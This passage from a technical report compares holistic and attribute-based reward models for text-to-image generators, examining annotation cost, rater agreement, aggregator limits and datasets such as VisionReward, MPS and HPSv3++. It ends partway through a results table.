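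The models used up to twelve attributes. Eight described the image itself: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. PaLI, a vision-language model, labelled these by answering questions such as "is the image bright?" The other four covered prompt alignment separately for objects, adjectives, actions and relations. VQ², an automatic checklist method like those described earlier, produced these labels.

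When VQ² had no question of a given type, the image counted as aligned on that attribute. Any image for a prompt as short as "a hedgehog" therefore counts as aligned on adjectives, actions and relations. In a set with many short prompts, some of the alignment labels would depend more on the length of the prompt than on the picture.

### A better fit for less money

The holistic model had a higher ROC-AUC on the held-out labels than the attribute models did, even when they used all twelve attributes. Attribute models that used both image quality and prompt alignment did better than those that used image quality alone, and the fitted aggregator put most of its weight on the alignment attributes.

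Collins and colleagues also compared the models by estimated annotation cost, assuming that every question costs the same. The holistic model's advantage was larger on this measure. The estimate reflects what a developer would pay if people answered the questions, but in these experiments PaLI and VQ² supplied the attribute labels without any human work.

The experiment changed the model's structure as well as the labels. The holistic network could use any pattern in its input that helped predict satisfaction. In the attribute models, the final stage received only the predicted attributes and could only add them up. The holistic model might therefore have performed better even if the attribute labels were useful.

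A fairer test of the labels would be to train a single network to predict both the overall verdict and the twelve attributes. The attribute labels could then help shape the hidden layers without limiting what the overall score can depend on. Developers can also combine the two approaches after training, as Ban and colleagues did when they added checklist scores to a preference model that doesn't explicitly check prompt alignment.

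### Why the attributes may not have helped

Collins and colleagues suggest four explanations. The human ratings may be a poor target, the AI labels may not match human judgement, the bottleneck model may be too simple, or the attributes may add nothing useful.

The averaged ratings are an awkward target because they mix three purposes, but the holistic model learned from the same averages, so this can't by itself explain why it did better. Averaging also hides the differences between purposes, which attribute scores are best suited to capture. If people want bright T-shirts and plain phone backgrounds, a developer could keep one attribute network and fit a separate aggregator for each purpose. The data would allow this test, and Collins and colleagues mention a breakdown by purpose as future work.

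A mismatch between the AI labels and human judgement is harder to assess, because no one rated the training images for the twelve attributes. PaLI may label an image "captivating" when most people wouldn't. Even when its labels are accurate, PaLI computes them from the image, without any data on the nine annotators' opinions. The labels can help a small network find useful features in its input, but human attribute ratings would also contain information about how people see the images.

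The bottleneck model's simplicity probably explains part of the result, since the holistic network was much more flexible. The input may also have favoured the holistic model, because the image features came from a predictor of overall beauty ratings. Those features may hold more information about what makes people like a picture than about, say, whether it is distorted.

The attributes may have been a poor choice. Collins and colleagues deliberately picked a range of positive and negative qualities, some more relevant than others. For example, few people choose a phone background because it is funny. The labels may also overlap. PaLI's answers about whether an image was blurry and whether it was malformed matched for 71% of the training images. This doesn't prove a strong link, because two unrelated labels would match for 68% of images if each answer were "no" for 80% of them.

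### Asking people to choose between the models' favourites

Predicting averaged ratings isn't what a reward model is ultimately for, so Collins and colleagues ran a second test that is closer to best-of-n selection. They generated new images for the test prompts and scored them with the holistic model and the twelve-attribute model. From these they selected 194 pairs of images on which the two models clearly disagreed, with one image scoring highly under each model. Three people per pair then chose the image they preferred, or answered "unsure". In separate tasks, people chose the image that was more distorted, brighter, more captivating and so on:

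| Question | Holistic model's pick (%) | Attribute model's pick (%) | Unsure (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred overall** | 25.6 | 24.9 | 49.5 | 52.7 |
| **More distorted** | 36.9 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 56.1 |
| **Brighter** | 30.2 | 26.1 | 43.6 | 18.4 |
| **More captivating** | 18.4 | 19.1 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| **More photorealistic** | 31.1 | 31.4 | 37.5 | 19.4 |
| **More chaotic** | 13.7 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 24.1 |
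| **More visually compelling** | 20.6 | 15.8 | 63.6 | 16.2 |
| **More disturbing** | 8.2 | 8.6 | 83.2 | 19.2 |
| **Funnier** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 98.6 | 12.8 |

The holistic model's advantage had disappeared. With three votes on each of 194 pairs, the percentages for overall preference correspond to 149 votes for its picks, 145 for the attribute model's picks and 288 "unsure". Of the 294 votes that favoured one image, 51% went to the holistic model's picks, with a margin of error of about six points, or more if votes on the same pair tend to agree. This is too imprecise to prove that the models are equally good.

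One reason for the change may be that ROC-AUC rewards predicting which prompts get high ratings, which doesn't help with best-of-n selection because all the images come from the same prompt. Suppose a test set has two prompts with four images each, and three images are good for the easier prompt but only one for the harder prompt. A model that scores every image for the easier prompt 0.8 and every image for the harder prompt 0.4 has an ROC-AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half, yet it can't distinguish between any two images for the same prompt. The holistic network took the prompt as input and could learn directly which kinds of prompt get high ratings, while the attribute model could use that information only through the attribute scores.

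The new images also came from a different generator, so they differed somewhat from the images both models were trained on. A small advantage on images similar to the training data could easily disappear on the new ones.

Collins and colleagues saw strong signals only for distortion and brightness, where the holistic model's picks led by four or five points. A simple test on the vote counts shows that even these gaps could be due to chance. The gap for "visually compelling" is more notable because fewer people expressed a view. It corresponds to 120 votes against 92, which falls just short of the usual significance threshold even if every vote is independent.

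The high rates of "unsure" may have different causes. People could probably tell whether an image was funny, but often neither image was, and the form had no separate answer for a tie. This makes "funny" a useless question for these images but not necessarily an unreliable one, and it might work well on cartoons. For "captivating" and "visually compelling", where more than 60% of the answers were "unsure", it is more plausible that people found the images hard to judge. In either case, a developer who pays for the question gets little information from most of the answers.

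### The price of an extra question

The answer times show that assuming all questions take equally long is inaccurate. Answering each of the eight attribute questions once took 186.4 seconds in total, while the overall question took 52.7 seconds. The full set therefore takes 3.5 times as long as the overall question, not eight times. In 100 hours, annotators could compare about 6,800 pairs overall or about 1,900 pairs on all eight attributes.

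A concept bottleneck model also needs overall answers to fit its aggregator. Collecting both attribute and overall answers for every pair raises the total to 239.1 seconds per pair, so 100 hours covers about 1,500 pairs. The aggregator has far fewer parameters than the attribute network, so it could be fitted on only some of the pairs, which would reduce the labeling time.

The distortion question alone took longer than the overall question, probably because people have to search the image for defects. The other seven questions averaged under 19 seconds each. A developer could therefore save a lot of rating time by choosing attributes carefully. For example, the questions for photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic together took 59.7 seconds, only slightly more than a single overall comparison.

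A question that people answer quickly can still take a lot of time per definite answer if most of them answer "unsure". Dividing the time per answer by the share of definite answers gives 31 seconds per definite answer for "photorealistic", 104 for overall preference, 114 for "disturbing" and about 900 for "funny", even though "funny" is the quickest question to answer.

These times are for comparing two images, whereas Collins and colleagues trained their models on labels for single images. Scoring one image could take more or less time. Each attribute was also a separate task, so people had to look at every pair again for each question. A single form with all eight questions would probably be faster, but it would make halo effects more likely.

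In the first experiment, the holistic model fitted the ratings better even when the models trained on the same number of images. Assuming a shorter, more realistic time for each attribute question would therefore narrow its lead per hour of annotation, but not reverse it.

### A target with known attributes

People may base their satisfaction on qualities that weren't among the twelve attributes. To remove this possibility, Collins and colleagues kept the images, ignored the prompts, and replaced the human ratings with labels from a decision tree they designed. The tree labelled each image good or bad by checking whether PaLI had called it photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic.

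A holistic model learned from the tree's final verdict, and three attribute models learned from different sets of PaLI's labels. The attribute model that used the same three attributes as the tree had a higher ROC-AUC than the holistic model. Adding the remaining image attributes brought little further benefit. The model that used only attributes outside the tree performed much worse.

It makes sense that the right attributes help here. Suppose an image is good only if it is photorealistic, visually compelling and not chaotic. The three yes/no labels have eight possible combinations, and seven of them lead to the verdict "bad". A holistic model is trained only on the verdict, so it has to infer from many examples what was wrong with each image. The attribute network is trained directly on labels that mark one image as not photorealistic and another as chaotic.

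The attribute model's gain was measured per image, not per answer. If people had supplied the labels and every question cost the same, the attribute model would have needed four answers per image, three for the matching attributes and one for the overall verdict, while the holistic model needed only one. The answer times above give a smaller gap, 112.4 seconds against 52.7, but for the same labeling time the attribute model would still get fewer than half as many images. Whether it would do better on a fixed budget depends on how quickly each model improves with more data.

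The artificial target also favoured attributes as much as possible. PaLI's labels had no errors relative to the target because the tree used the same labels. Human ratings would contain noise and halo effects, and a developer wouldn't know the rule that people follow.

When the tree's attributes were missing, the aggregator relied on related ones, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling", but this wasn't enough to make up the difference. In the first experiment, the attribute list may cover the real reasons for people's satisfaction just as poorly. A person choosing a phone background might care whether the image leaves room for icons, and none of the twelve attributes captures that.

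Even the model with the right attributes did not reach a perfect score. Collins and colleagues suspect that the fixed image features lack the detail the network needs to predict PaLI's labels accurately. The aggregator could also be responsible, depending on the rule it has to reproduce. Giving the aggregator PaLI's actual labels instead of the network's predictions would separate the two causes, since any remaining errors would come from the aggregator.

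### What a weighted sum can represent

A decision tree can express rules that a weighted sum can't. Compare two rules for good images, both using the attributes from the second experiment:

- **Checklist rule:** the image must be realistic and compelling and not chaotic.
- **Conditional rule:** if the image is realistic, it must be compelling; otherwise, it must be chaotic.

The conditional rule could describe someone who wants striking photographs and wild cartoons. Four images are enough to show the difference, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

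| Image | Realistic | Compelling | Chaotic | Checklist rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Striking, calm photograph** | 1 | 1 | 0 | good | good |
| **Dull, cluttered photograph** | 1 | 0 | 1 | bad | bad |
| **Plain, wild cartoon** | 0 | 0 | 1 | bad | good |
| **Striking, calm cartoon** | 0 | 1 | 0 | bad | bad |

A weighted sum can implement the checklist rule. If "realistic" and "compelling" each have a weight of 1 and "chaotic" has a weight of −1, the striking photograph scores 2 and no other combination of the three attributes scores more than 1. A threshold of 1.5 then separates good images from bad ones.

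For the conditional rule, no weights work. Call them a for realistic, b for compelling and c for chaotic. The four images, from top to bottom, then score

a + b, a + c, c and b

The two good images under this rule are the striking photograph and the wild cartoon, and the two bad images are the dull photograph and the striking cartoon. Each pair's scores add up to a + b + c. If both good images scored above some threshold and both bad ones below it, the good pair would have the larger total, so no threshold can separate the good images from the bad ones in this way.

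Comparing the images in pairs shows the same contradiction more directly. Among photographs, the rule requires b to be greater than c, because being compelling matters more than being chaotic. Among cartoons, it requires c to be greater than b. This reversal is the dependence in value described earlier. Logistic regression doesn't solve the problem, because it only converts the weighted sum into a probability, without changing the order.

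A formula that multiplies attributes does solve it:

reward = realistic × compelling + (1 − realistic) × chaotic

This gives 1 to both good images and 0 to both bad ones. But a developer seldom knows which attributes to multiply. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, so an aggregator with every pairwise product has 78 weights, not counting a constant. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per weight, fitting them would take about 1,200 to 1,600 overall ratings, 6.5 times as many as a plain weighted sum needs.

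*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a different remedy for text responses. One part of the model sets each attribute's weight from the prompt, and another scores the response on each attribute. For images, such a model could reward brightness when the prompt asks for a cheerful scene and penalise it when the prompt asks for a frightening one. It could follow the conditional rule if the prompt specified a photograph or a cartoon, but not if the prompt left the style open, because its weights depend on the prompt and not on the generated image.

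How often people's preferences are conditional is an empirical question, but at least one set of rating instructions is based on the assumption that they are. *KnowVis* (2026), a method for testing whether image generators get facts about the world right, tells annotators not to average their attribute scores when they rate overall satisfaction. Under its instructions, an error can outweigh an attractive image when the prompt depends strongly on factual knowledge, while strong visuals can partly compensate for a minor mistake when the prompt is more open-ended. A single set of attribute weights can't fit both cases, although weights that depend on the prompt might.

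### Choosing what to ask

The second experiment leaves a practical problem, since developers don't know in advance which attributes matter. Collins and colleagues mention choosing those that correlate most strongly with the overall rating. This requires some overall ratings first, so a developer might collect both kinds of rating for a small pilot set and then drop the attributes that predict the overall rating poorly.

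A simple correlation can miss attributes that matter only under certain conditions. Under the conditional rule above, being compelling helps photographs but is irrelevant for cartoons. If most of the images are cartoons, its correlation with the overall verdict would be close to zero, and a developer might drop the question even though the answer determines the verdict on every photograph. A simple correlation also misses attributes that rarely vary in the pilot images, just as "funny" rarely varied in the comparison of the two models' picks.

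Developers can also choose different questions for different items. Laguna and colleagues tested this on pairs of text responses, with GPT-4o supplying labels for ten attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and readability. After each round of training, their method selected the attribute labels with the highest expected information gain. Roughly speaking, it looks for questions on which different plausible versions of the model give confident but conflicting answers:

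gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each prediction

Suppose half of the versions are 90% sure that response A is clearer, and the other half are 90% sure that response B is. The average prediction is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each version's uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, so the question is worth asking. If every version gives a 50% chance because the responses are equally clear, the gain is zero. Asking the questions with the most uncertain average predictions wouldn't distinguish these cases, and this simpler strategy made little difference in the experiment.

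The selective method improved the accuracy of the attribute predictions faster than random selection did, but the accuracy of the overall preferences stayed about the same. This fits the small effect of extra attributes in the second experiment by Collins and colleagues, though the data here are text and the labels again come from a model. Better attribute scores can still be worth paying for if the developer wants to inspect or reweight them, but they are harder to justify if the only goal is to predict which response people prefer.

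### Why finer feedback worked better for text

Part of the reason to expect gains from attribute labels came from research on text generation. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark irrelevant or repetitive passages in long answers to factual questions, then mark factual errors, and then note missing information. For comparison, the same group of workers gave overall preferences between pairs of answers.

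A language model trained with the three error-based rewards made fewer errors of each kind than one trained on the overall preferences. When annotators compared the two models' answers overall, they preferred the error-based model in 30.5% of 200 cases and the preference-based model in 24.5%, with 45% ties. The difference of 61 wins to 49 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that the error-based rewards reduced errors is stronger than the evidence that people liked the answers better overall.

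Detailed labels also compared much better on cost for text than they do for images. Marking errors and giving preferences both took about six minutes per question. Long texts are slow to compare, and workers who gave preferences had to read four answers to each question, while those who marked errors read only one. An image takes seconds to look at, so other labels are unlikely to be cheaper than an overall judgement.

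Unlike the image labels, the error marks also showed where the problem was, so Wu and colleagues could reward or penalise the language model after each sentence or part of a sentence. They isolated the value of this location information in a separate experiment on toxic language. The same automatic toxicity detector supplied the reward either once for the whole text or after every sentence. The average worst-case toxicity score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one overall reward and to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. Because the experiment had only one attribute, the additional improvement from sentence-level rewards came from knowing where the toxicity occurred.

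Collins and colleagues gave each attribute a single label for the whole image, so their results don't rule out a similar benefit from marking regions. They also used a more demanding test of their attributes, which was whether a fitted aggregator could use them to predict a held-out overall rating. Wu and colleagues set the weights by hand and judged the attributes mainly by whether they reduced the intended errors.

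The rating rules for text also limited one kind of overlap between attributes. Annotators checked facts only in passages they hadn't already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, so the same words didn't lose points twice. The rewards still conflicted. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from about 99 to 75 tokens (words or parts of words) and became less complete. A developer can use such trade-offs to control a generator, but has to decide how much completeness to give up for relevance.

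### Averaging attributes for a painting generator

A later experiment on images, *Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared three levels of detail in the training signal. The researchers worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes in seven groups, such as composition, colour and brushwork. An AI agent then labelled 10,277 paintings with the attributes that applied to each. The researchers used these labels to train the image generator SDXL without a separate reward model.

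In the simplest version, they averaged the seven groups into one score per painting. In another, they reduced each group to a "winning" or "losing" label. The full version kept the individual good and bad attributes. They counted the bad attributes that the AI agent found in the generated paintings, and scored the paintings with HPSv2, a model of human preferences:

| Training signal | Bad attributes per image (lower is better) | HPSv2 score (higher is better) |
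|---|---|---|
| **None (original SDXL)** | 5.84 | 0.2646 |
| **One average score** | 5.84 | 0.2649 |
| **Winning or losing label for each group** | 5.27 | 0.2921 |
| **Individual good and bad attributes** | 5.18 | 0.3039 |

Training on the average score barely helped, while training on labels for each group produced most of the reduction in bad attributes. Training on labels for individual attributes reduced them only slightly further but brought a larger gain in the HPSv2 score. Meng and colleagues conclude that more detailed feedback improves performance.

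However, the average score isn't a substitute for a holistic human rating. It weights the seven groups equally and ignores everything outside them, whereas a person judging a whole painting can give some groups more weight and consider other qualities. The average's failure suggests that averaging attribute labels can destroy useful information, but not that holistic human ratings would have worked equally badly. The comparison also favours the attribute labels, because the agent that supplied them also counted the bad attributes in the results.

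Meng and colleagues also trained with fractions of the detailed dataset, which allows a rough comparison at a fixed labeling budget. With individual attributes labeled for half of the paintings, the generator produced 5.53 bad attributes per image and an HPSv2 score of 0.2917. Simple labels for all the paintings gave fewer bad attributes, 5.27, and almost the same HPSv2 score. If human experts supplied the labels and took twice as long on the detailed ones, simple labels would give fewer bad attributes for the same labeling time, although detailed labels do better when both cover the same paintings.

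## Reward models built on attribute ratings from people

AI models supplied the attribute labels in the image experiments above. Several reward models have instead learned from people's attribute judgements, often on tens of thousands of images. These systems show how such judgements are converted into a score and what information is lost in the process. They are weaker evidence that attribute labels work better than overall ones, because each system changed the images, and usually the underlying model, as well as the labels.

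### From one click to several scores

The first large datasets recorded only which image people preferred overall. Users of the Pick-a-Pic website wrote their own prompts and chose the better of two images, and PickScore was trained on these choices. The HPD and HPDv2 datasets, used to train HPS and HPSv2, also contain overall choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, count 583,747 choices in Pick-a-Pic, 98,807 in HPD and 798,090 in HPDv2. ImageReward's annotators also rated prompt alignment and fidelity before ranking the images, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its developers merged these qualities into one overall score.

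*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of much more detailed labels for about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images. Annotators first marked points where the image looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each point stood for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, so a few clicks could cover a misshapen wing. Annotators then clicked the prompt words that the image got wrong, and scored plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. Three people annotated each image. The researchers averaged the annotators' scores and marked regions, and took a majority vote on the words.

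All three annotators gave the same score in about 25% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in about 85%. If three raters drew their scores at random, with 40% threes, 20% each of twos and fours, and 10% each of ones and fives, they would all agree 8% of the time and be within a point of each other 41% of the time. The annotators agreed more often than that, but a one-point difference is large when most images score near the middle of the scale.

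The RichHF-18K scores also give a rough idea of which attributes Pick-a-Pic's clicks captured. PickScore correlated at 0.35 with the human alignment scores, 0.13 with aesthetics and 0.01 with plausibility. All three figures are probably too low, because PickScore was trained to rank images for the same prompt, while these correlations compare images for different prompts. But this doesn't explain why the correlation is so much lower for plausibility than for alignment. Perhaps people choosing a favourite image overlook flaws such as a sixth finger, or perhaps PickScore fails to detect them.

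Marked regions, unlike scores, also show which parts of an image to fix. Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the marks, then had a generator redraw only the flagged parts.

Zhang and colleagues collected less detail on many more images. For each of 918,315 pairs, three annotators scored both images from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail quality, alignment and overall quality. They reduced each pair of scores to a win, a loss or a tie, so 5 against 1 counts the same as 4 against 3. After a trial round, the researchers excluded people whose answers differed too much from the majority's. This makes the remaining annotators agree more, partly by removing people with unusual tastes.

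The reward model MPS gives a separate score for each of four dimensions. It receives a few words that describe the dimension, such as "light, color, clarity" for aesthetics, and attends to the parts of the prompt related to those words. Overall quality is the fourth dimension and has its own labels. MPS therefore needs no aggregator, and its overall score isn't limited to a weighted sum of the other three.

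The design does little to keep the labels independent. Annotators scored all four dimensions on one screen and were told to base the overall score partly on the other three. Also, 80% of the pairs came from two different generators, and mixing better and worse generators can itself make attributes correlate.

### A checklist with learned weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides human judgement much more finely. Its rating form for images covers five dimensions (alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion), split into 18 narrower aspects. Raters judge each aspect on a graded list of options. The options for the clarity aspect, for example, are very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. The researchers turned each list into yes/no questions, so an image marked "clear" gets a no for "Is the image very clear?" and a yes for "Is the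 image clear?", "Does the image avoid being blurry?" and "Does the image avoid being completely blurry?" Applying 61 questions to each of 48,000 images produced about 3 million answers.

Trained annotators worked from a guide with more than ten examples for each judgement, and their yes/no answers agreed 89.29% of the time. Converting their choices to yes/no answers raises this figure, which helps make agreement look much higher than in RichHF-18K. Two annotators who choose neighbouring options when rating clarity, for example, still agree on three of the four questions. Chance agreement is also high because most images were ordinary on most aspects. If 60% of images are ordinary on an aspect, 15% are one step better, 15% are one step worse and 5% are at each extreme, raters who chose at random in these proportions would agree on 79% of the yes/no answers. Agreement of 89% would then correspond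 to a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.48.

Xu and colleagues trained CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer the questions. Because one answer was much more common than the other for many questions, they discarded answers until "yes" and "no" were about equally frequent. This balancing stops the model from scoring well by always giving the common answer, but it left only 97,680 answers for 40,743 images, about 4% of what the annotation had produced for those images.

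The second stage makes VisionReward a concept bottleneck reward model that combines the answers in a weighted sum. Each "yes" adds that question's learned weight to the reward. Xu and colleagues fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss on 44,000 pairs from HPDv2 and ImageReward's dataset, each labeled with an overall preference.

Far fewer pairs would have been enough. With 200 pairs, the fitted weights predicted 77.6% of preferences in the HPDv2 test set. Accuracy rose to 80.6% with 1,000 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, then stayed the same with 8,000. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per attribute gives 900 to 1,200 pairs for 60 questions, which is about where accuracy levels off.

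### Why some sensible questions got negative weights

Every question is worded so that "yes" should be good. Even so, the first fit gave some of them negative weights, which Xu and colleagues attribute to correlations among the answers. A small case shows how this happens. Take two answers, scaled to have equal variance, that correlate with preference at ρ₁ and ρ₂ and with each other at r. The best weights in an ordinary linear regression are proportional to

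ρ₁ − rρ₂ and ρ₂ − rρ₁

With ρ₁ = 0.3, ρ₂ = 0.2 and r = 0.8, these come to 0.14 and −0.04. People prefer images with a "yes" on the second question, but the first answer already provides that information. Once the first answer is known, a "yes" on the second slightly lowers the prediction.

A negative weight can be harmless when the model only predicts preferences, but in reinforcement learning a generator could raise its reward by making details coarser or colours uglier. To make the fit more robust to the correlations, Xu and colleagues set all negative weights to zero after each pass through the data and continued fitting until the weights stopped changing. This barely affected accuracy, and it also removes this incentive in reinforcement learning. However, it rules out penalties for excesses such as very bright light.

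In the final model, 27 of the 60 listed questions have a weight of zero, and another five only check whether something, such as a hand, is present. All four questions about realistic details have zero weight, although their answers correlate with preference at 0.10 to 0.18. "Are the human hands perfect?" has a positive weight of 0.072, although its correlation with preference is slightly negative. So the visible weights don't show how much people care about each quality. A developer who wants more realistic images also can't scale up the existing weights for realistic details, because they are zero, and would have to choose new ones by hand.

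The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has by far the largest weight, 2.354. The other positive weights add up to 2.244, and the largest of them is 0.583, for "Is the image not empty?" For images, the answer to the alignment question comes from VQAScore, an existing automatic model, and not from the new human ratings. VQAScore gives a graded value, so its real influence depends on how much that value varies between images.

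VisionReward's accuracy also varies by question. On a test of image questions, it answered 79–84% correctly in each of four dimensions, compared with 62–73% for GPT-4o. But on "Do the human hands avoid obvious errors?" VisionReward's accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. A developer who reads the checklist to find out why an image scored badly may therefore get some wrong explanations.

### Checklist scores against overall scores

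Xu and colleagues compared VisionReward with several earlier models on two sets of image pairs. MonetBench, their own test, has 500 pairs of SDXL images, and its figures here leave out ties:

| Reward model | Source of the score | HPDv2 accuracy (%) | MonetBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageReward** | Overall rankings | 74.0 | 56.5 |
| **PickScore** | Overall choices | 79.8 | 57.6 |
| **HPSv2** | Overall choices | 83.3 | 55.6 |
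| **MPS** | Choices on four dimensions | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| **VQAScore** | Automatic alignment check | 69.7 | 56.5 |
| **VisionReward** | Checklist, alignment check and overall choices | 81.7 | 59.5 |

On HPDv2, VisionReward is slightly less accurate than HPSv2, which learned only from overall choices. On MonetBench, VisionReward leads PickScore by 1.9 points, but with a test of this size, each accuracy has a margin of error of more than four points. MPS and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, but only MPS had labels for separate dimensions. They are level on HPDv2, and HPSv2 is ahead on MonetBench. The two models also learned from different images, so this doesn't show that the extra dimensions made MPS less accurate.

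The checklist does improve accuracy over the alignment score alone. VisionReward is 12 points more accurate than VQAScore on HPDv2 and 3 points more accurate on MonetBench, but HPDv2 supplied 24,000 of the 44,000 pairs used to fit the weights. Accuracy also increased as Xu and colleagues added questions, which supports a long checklist over a short one. A model without a checklist, however, isn't limited to what the questions cover.

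VisionReward's results don't show whether the label format caused its lead on MonetBench or its deficit on HPDv2, because the images, the underlying model and the format all changed together. Xu and colleagues didn't train CogVLM2 on overall labels alone, but a researcher could do so fairly easily and compare it with the checklist version. The 48,000 images come in equal parts from Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward's dataset, which already contain overall judgements.

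### Keeping only the pairs that agree on every dimension

Xu and colleagues also used VisionReward to train image generators with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a generator on pairs of winning and losing images, so the reward model is needed only to choose the pairs. Normally, the image with the higher total score wins. Xu and colleagues also required the winner to score at least as high as the loser on every dimension. In the owl example from the start of this report, image A has better realism and image B has better prompt alignment, so this requirement would exclude the pair regardless of the total scores.

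The rule requires a win or a tie on every aspect because a higher total score can hide a loss on one of them. It is meant to stop the generator from giving up one quality for another. Xu and colleagues scored 10,000 human choices from Pick-a-Pic and found biases on several aspects, which also appeared in images from a generator trained on Pick-a-Pic.

They generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which makes about 1.77 million possible pairs, and kept 760,000, or 43%. If scores on the five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one image would beat the other on all five only 6% of the time. Ties account for some of the difference, since two harmless landscapes will often tie on safety and on the questions about bodies. But ties alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the dimension scores probably also tend to rise and fall together.

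Xu and colleagues tested the rule on a video generator, training on about 5,000 pairs with and without it. About 28% of the pairs selected by total score alone broke the rule. VisionReward's average total rose from 4.303 before training to 4.515 without the rule and 4.573 with it. The alignment score fell from 1.733 to 1.697 without the rule but rose to 1.766 with it. The videos became less dynamic in both cases, but the drop was smaller with the rule.

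The benefit depended on how strictly the researchers applied the rule. Requiring consistency on each narrower aspect gave a total of 4.539, and requiring it on each question gave 4.514, which was no better than having no rule. The researchers had to accept smaller differences in total score to find 5,000 pairs under the stricter versions, which probably made the pairs less informative. VisionReward both selected the training pairs and produced all of these scores, so higher scores don't show that people liked the videos better.

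For images, the researchers compared three sources of training pairs, using matched settings and similar numbers of pairs: VisionReward with the consistency rule, HPSv2's overall scores, and human choices from Pick-a-Pic. The resulting images averaged 22.61, 22.58 and 22.45 on PickScore, respectively, and 0.289, 0.292 and 0.286 on HPSv2, where the generator trained on HPSv2's own choices scored slightly higher than the others. Human judges liked the VisionReward version best. This is the work's closest comparison of attribute and overall scores as a training signal, but the two reward models also differ in size and training data, and only VisionReward used the consistency rule.

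The rule discards every pair with a trade-off, and those pairs contain the evidence about how much realism people would give up for a better match to the prompt. The rule also doesn't remove the halo effect. If an annotator's liking for an image raised all of its scores, and the model learned to do the same, the pair would pass more easily.

### Choosing the best and worst of six images

HPSv3 learned from overall preferences between images by older and newer generators. Its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds separate labels for prompt fidelity and aesthetic quality. Its dataset was built from about 185,000 prompts, each with six images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. Annotators chose the best and worst of the six separately for each dimension. If they couldn't tell the six apart on one dimension, the developers discarded the set for that dimension.

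The second dimension is much broader than its name suggests. It covers anatomy, physical common sense, texture and visible artifacts as well as composition and colour. Annotators had to treat severe structural errors as worse than a generally artificial look, and they couldn't choose an image with a collapsed structure as the best. In effect, they gave an overall rating of everything except the match to the prompt, with the instructions setting part of the weighting. They didn't have to separate beauty from realism, but as a result the labels don't distinguish choices based on one from choices based on the other.

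Three features of the design limit false correlations between the dimensions. Annotators made a separate choice for each dimension. All six images came from the same generator, so differences between generators couldn't make the dimensions correlate. Discarding ties removed cases where a forced choice would have encouraged a halo effect. For example, if all six images show owls jumping in a forest, an annotator who must pick the most faithful one might well pick the prettiest.

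A drawback of discarding ties is that the model is never trained on sets of equally faithful images, which should get equal fidelity scores. The remaining data also lean towards prompts that are difficult for Qwen-Image, since those are the prompts on which its images differ.

The dataset discards even more information from the sets it keeps. Six images form 15 pairs, and knowing the best and worst images determines the winner in nine of them: five that include the best image and five that include the worst, with one pair counted twice. HPSv3++ trains only on that shared pair, the best image against the worst. Its label is probably the most reliable of the nine, but the model is not directly trained to distinguish the best image from the second best, which matters for best-of-n selection.

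*HPSv3++* gives no figure for agreement between annotators. Supervisors inspected the labels, and the developers then removed any pair for which both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with the human choice. This filtering, along with the removal of duplicates and unsuitable prompts, cut the fidelity pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000.

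Using HPSv3 as a judge could bring back some of the dependence between attribute ratings that separate questions were meant to avoid. HPSv3 predicts overall preference, so it is most likely to reject a fidelity label when the more faithful image is less attractive. The other judge assessed the named dimension, and a pair was kept if either judge agreed with the annotator, which limits this effect. The test pairs come from the same filtered dataset, so they probably include fewer hard cases than the unfiltered data.

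### Two kinds of label, one score

After collecting separate labels, the developers trained a model that gives each image a single score. Pairs from both dimensions go into the same Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose image A wins on aesthetics and image B wins on fidelity, and both choices are in the training data. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss for the two pairs is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

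This is smallest at d = 0, so the model learns to treat the images as equal. More generally, if a share p of the labels favours images like A, the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The number of pairs for each dimension therefore determines its weight. The first stage of training used 100,463 aesthetic pairs and 91,003 fidelity pairs, so where the two consistently conflict, the model scores the more aesthetic image 0.10 higher. A developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model, because the final score does not separate the dimensions.

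This first stage also protects what HPSv3 had learned from overall preferences. At each step, the training program computes one update from the new attribute pairs and another from HPSv3's old data. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of the new one:

g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

For example, if the old update is (1, 0) and the new one is (−0.5, 1), the model moves by (0, 1). Overall preferences take priority where the two conflict, and attribute labels can change the model elsewhere.

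A second stage adds unlabelled images from four generators of different strengths. It trains the model to rank images across generators and to spread out the scores it gives to images for the same prompt. The model also receives an estimate of how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has progressed. The only human labels in this stage are the aesthetic pairs. Accuracy changed as follows:

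| Version | Overall preferences, HPDv3 (%) | Aesthetics (%) | Prompt fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
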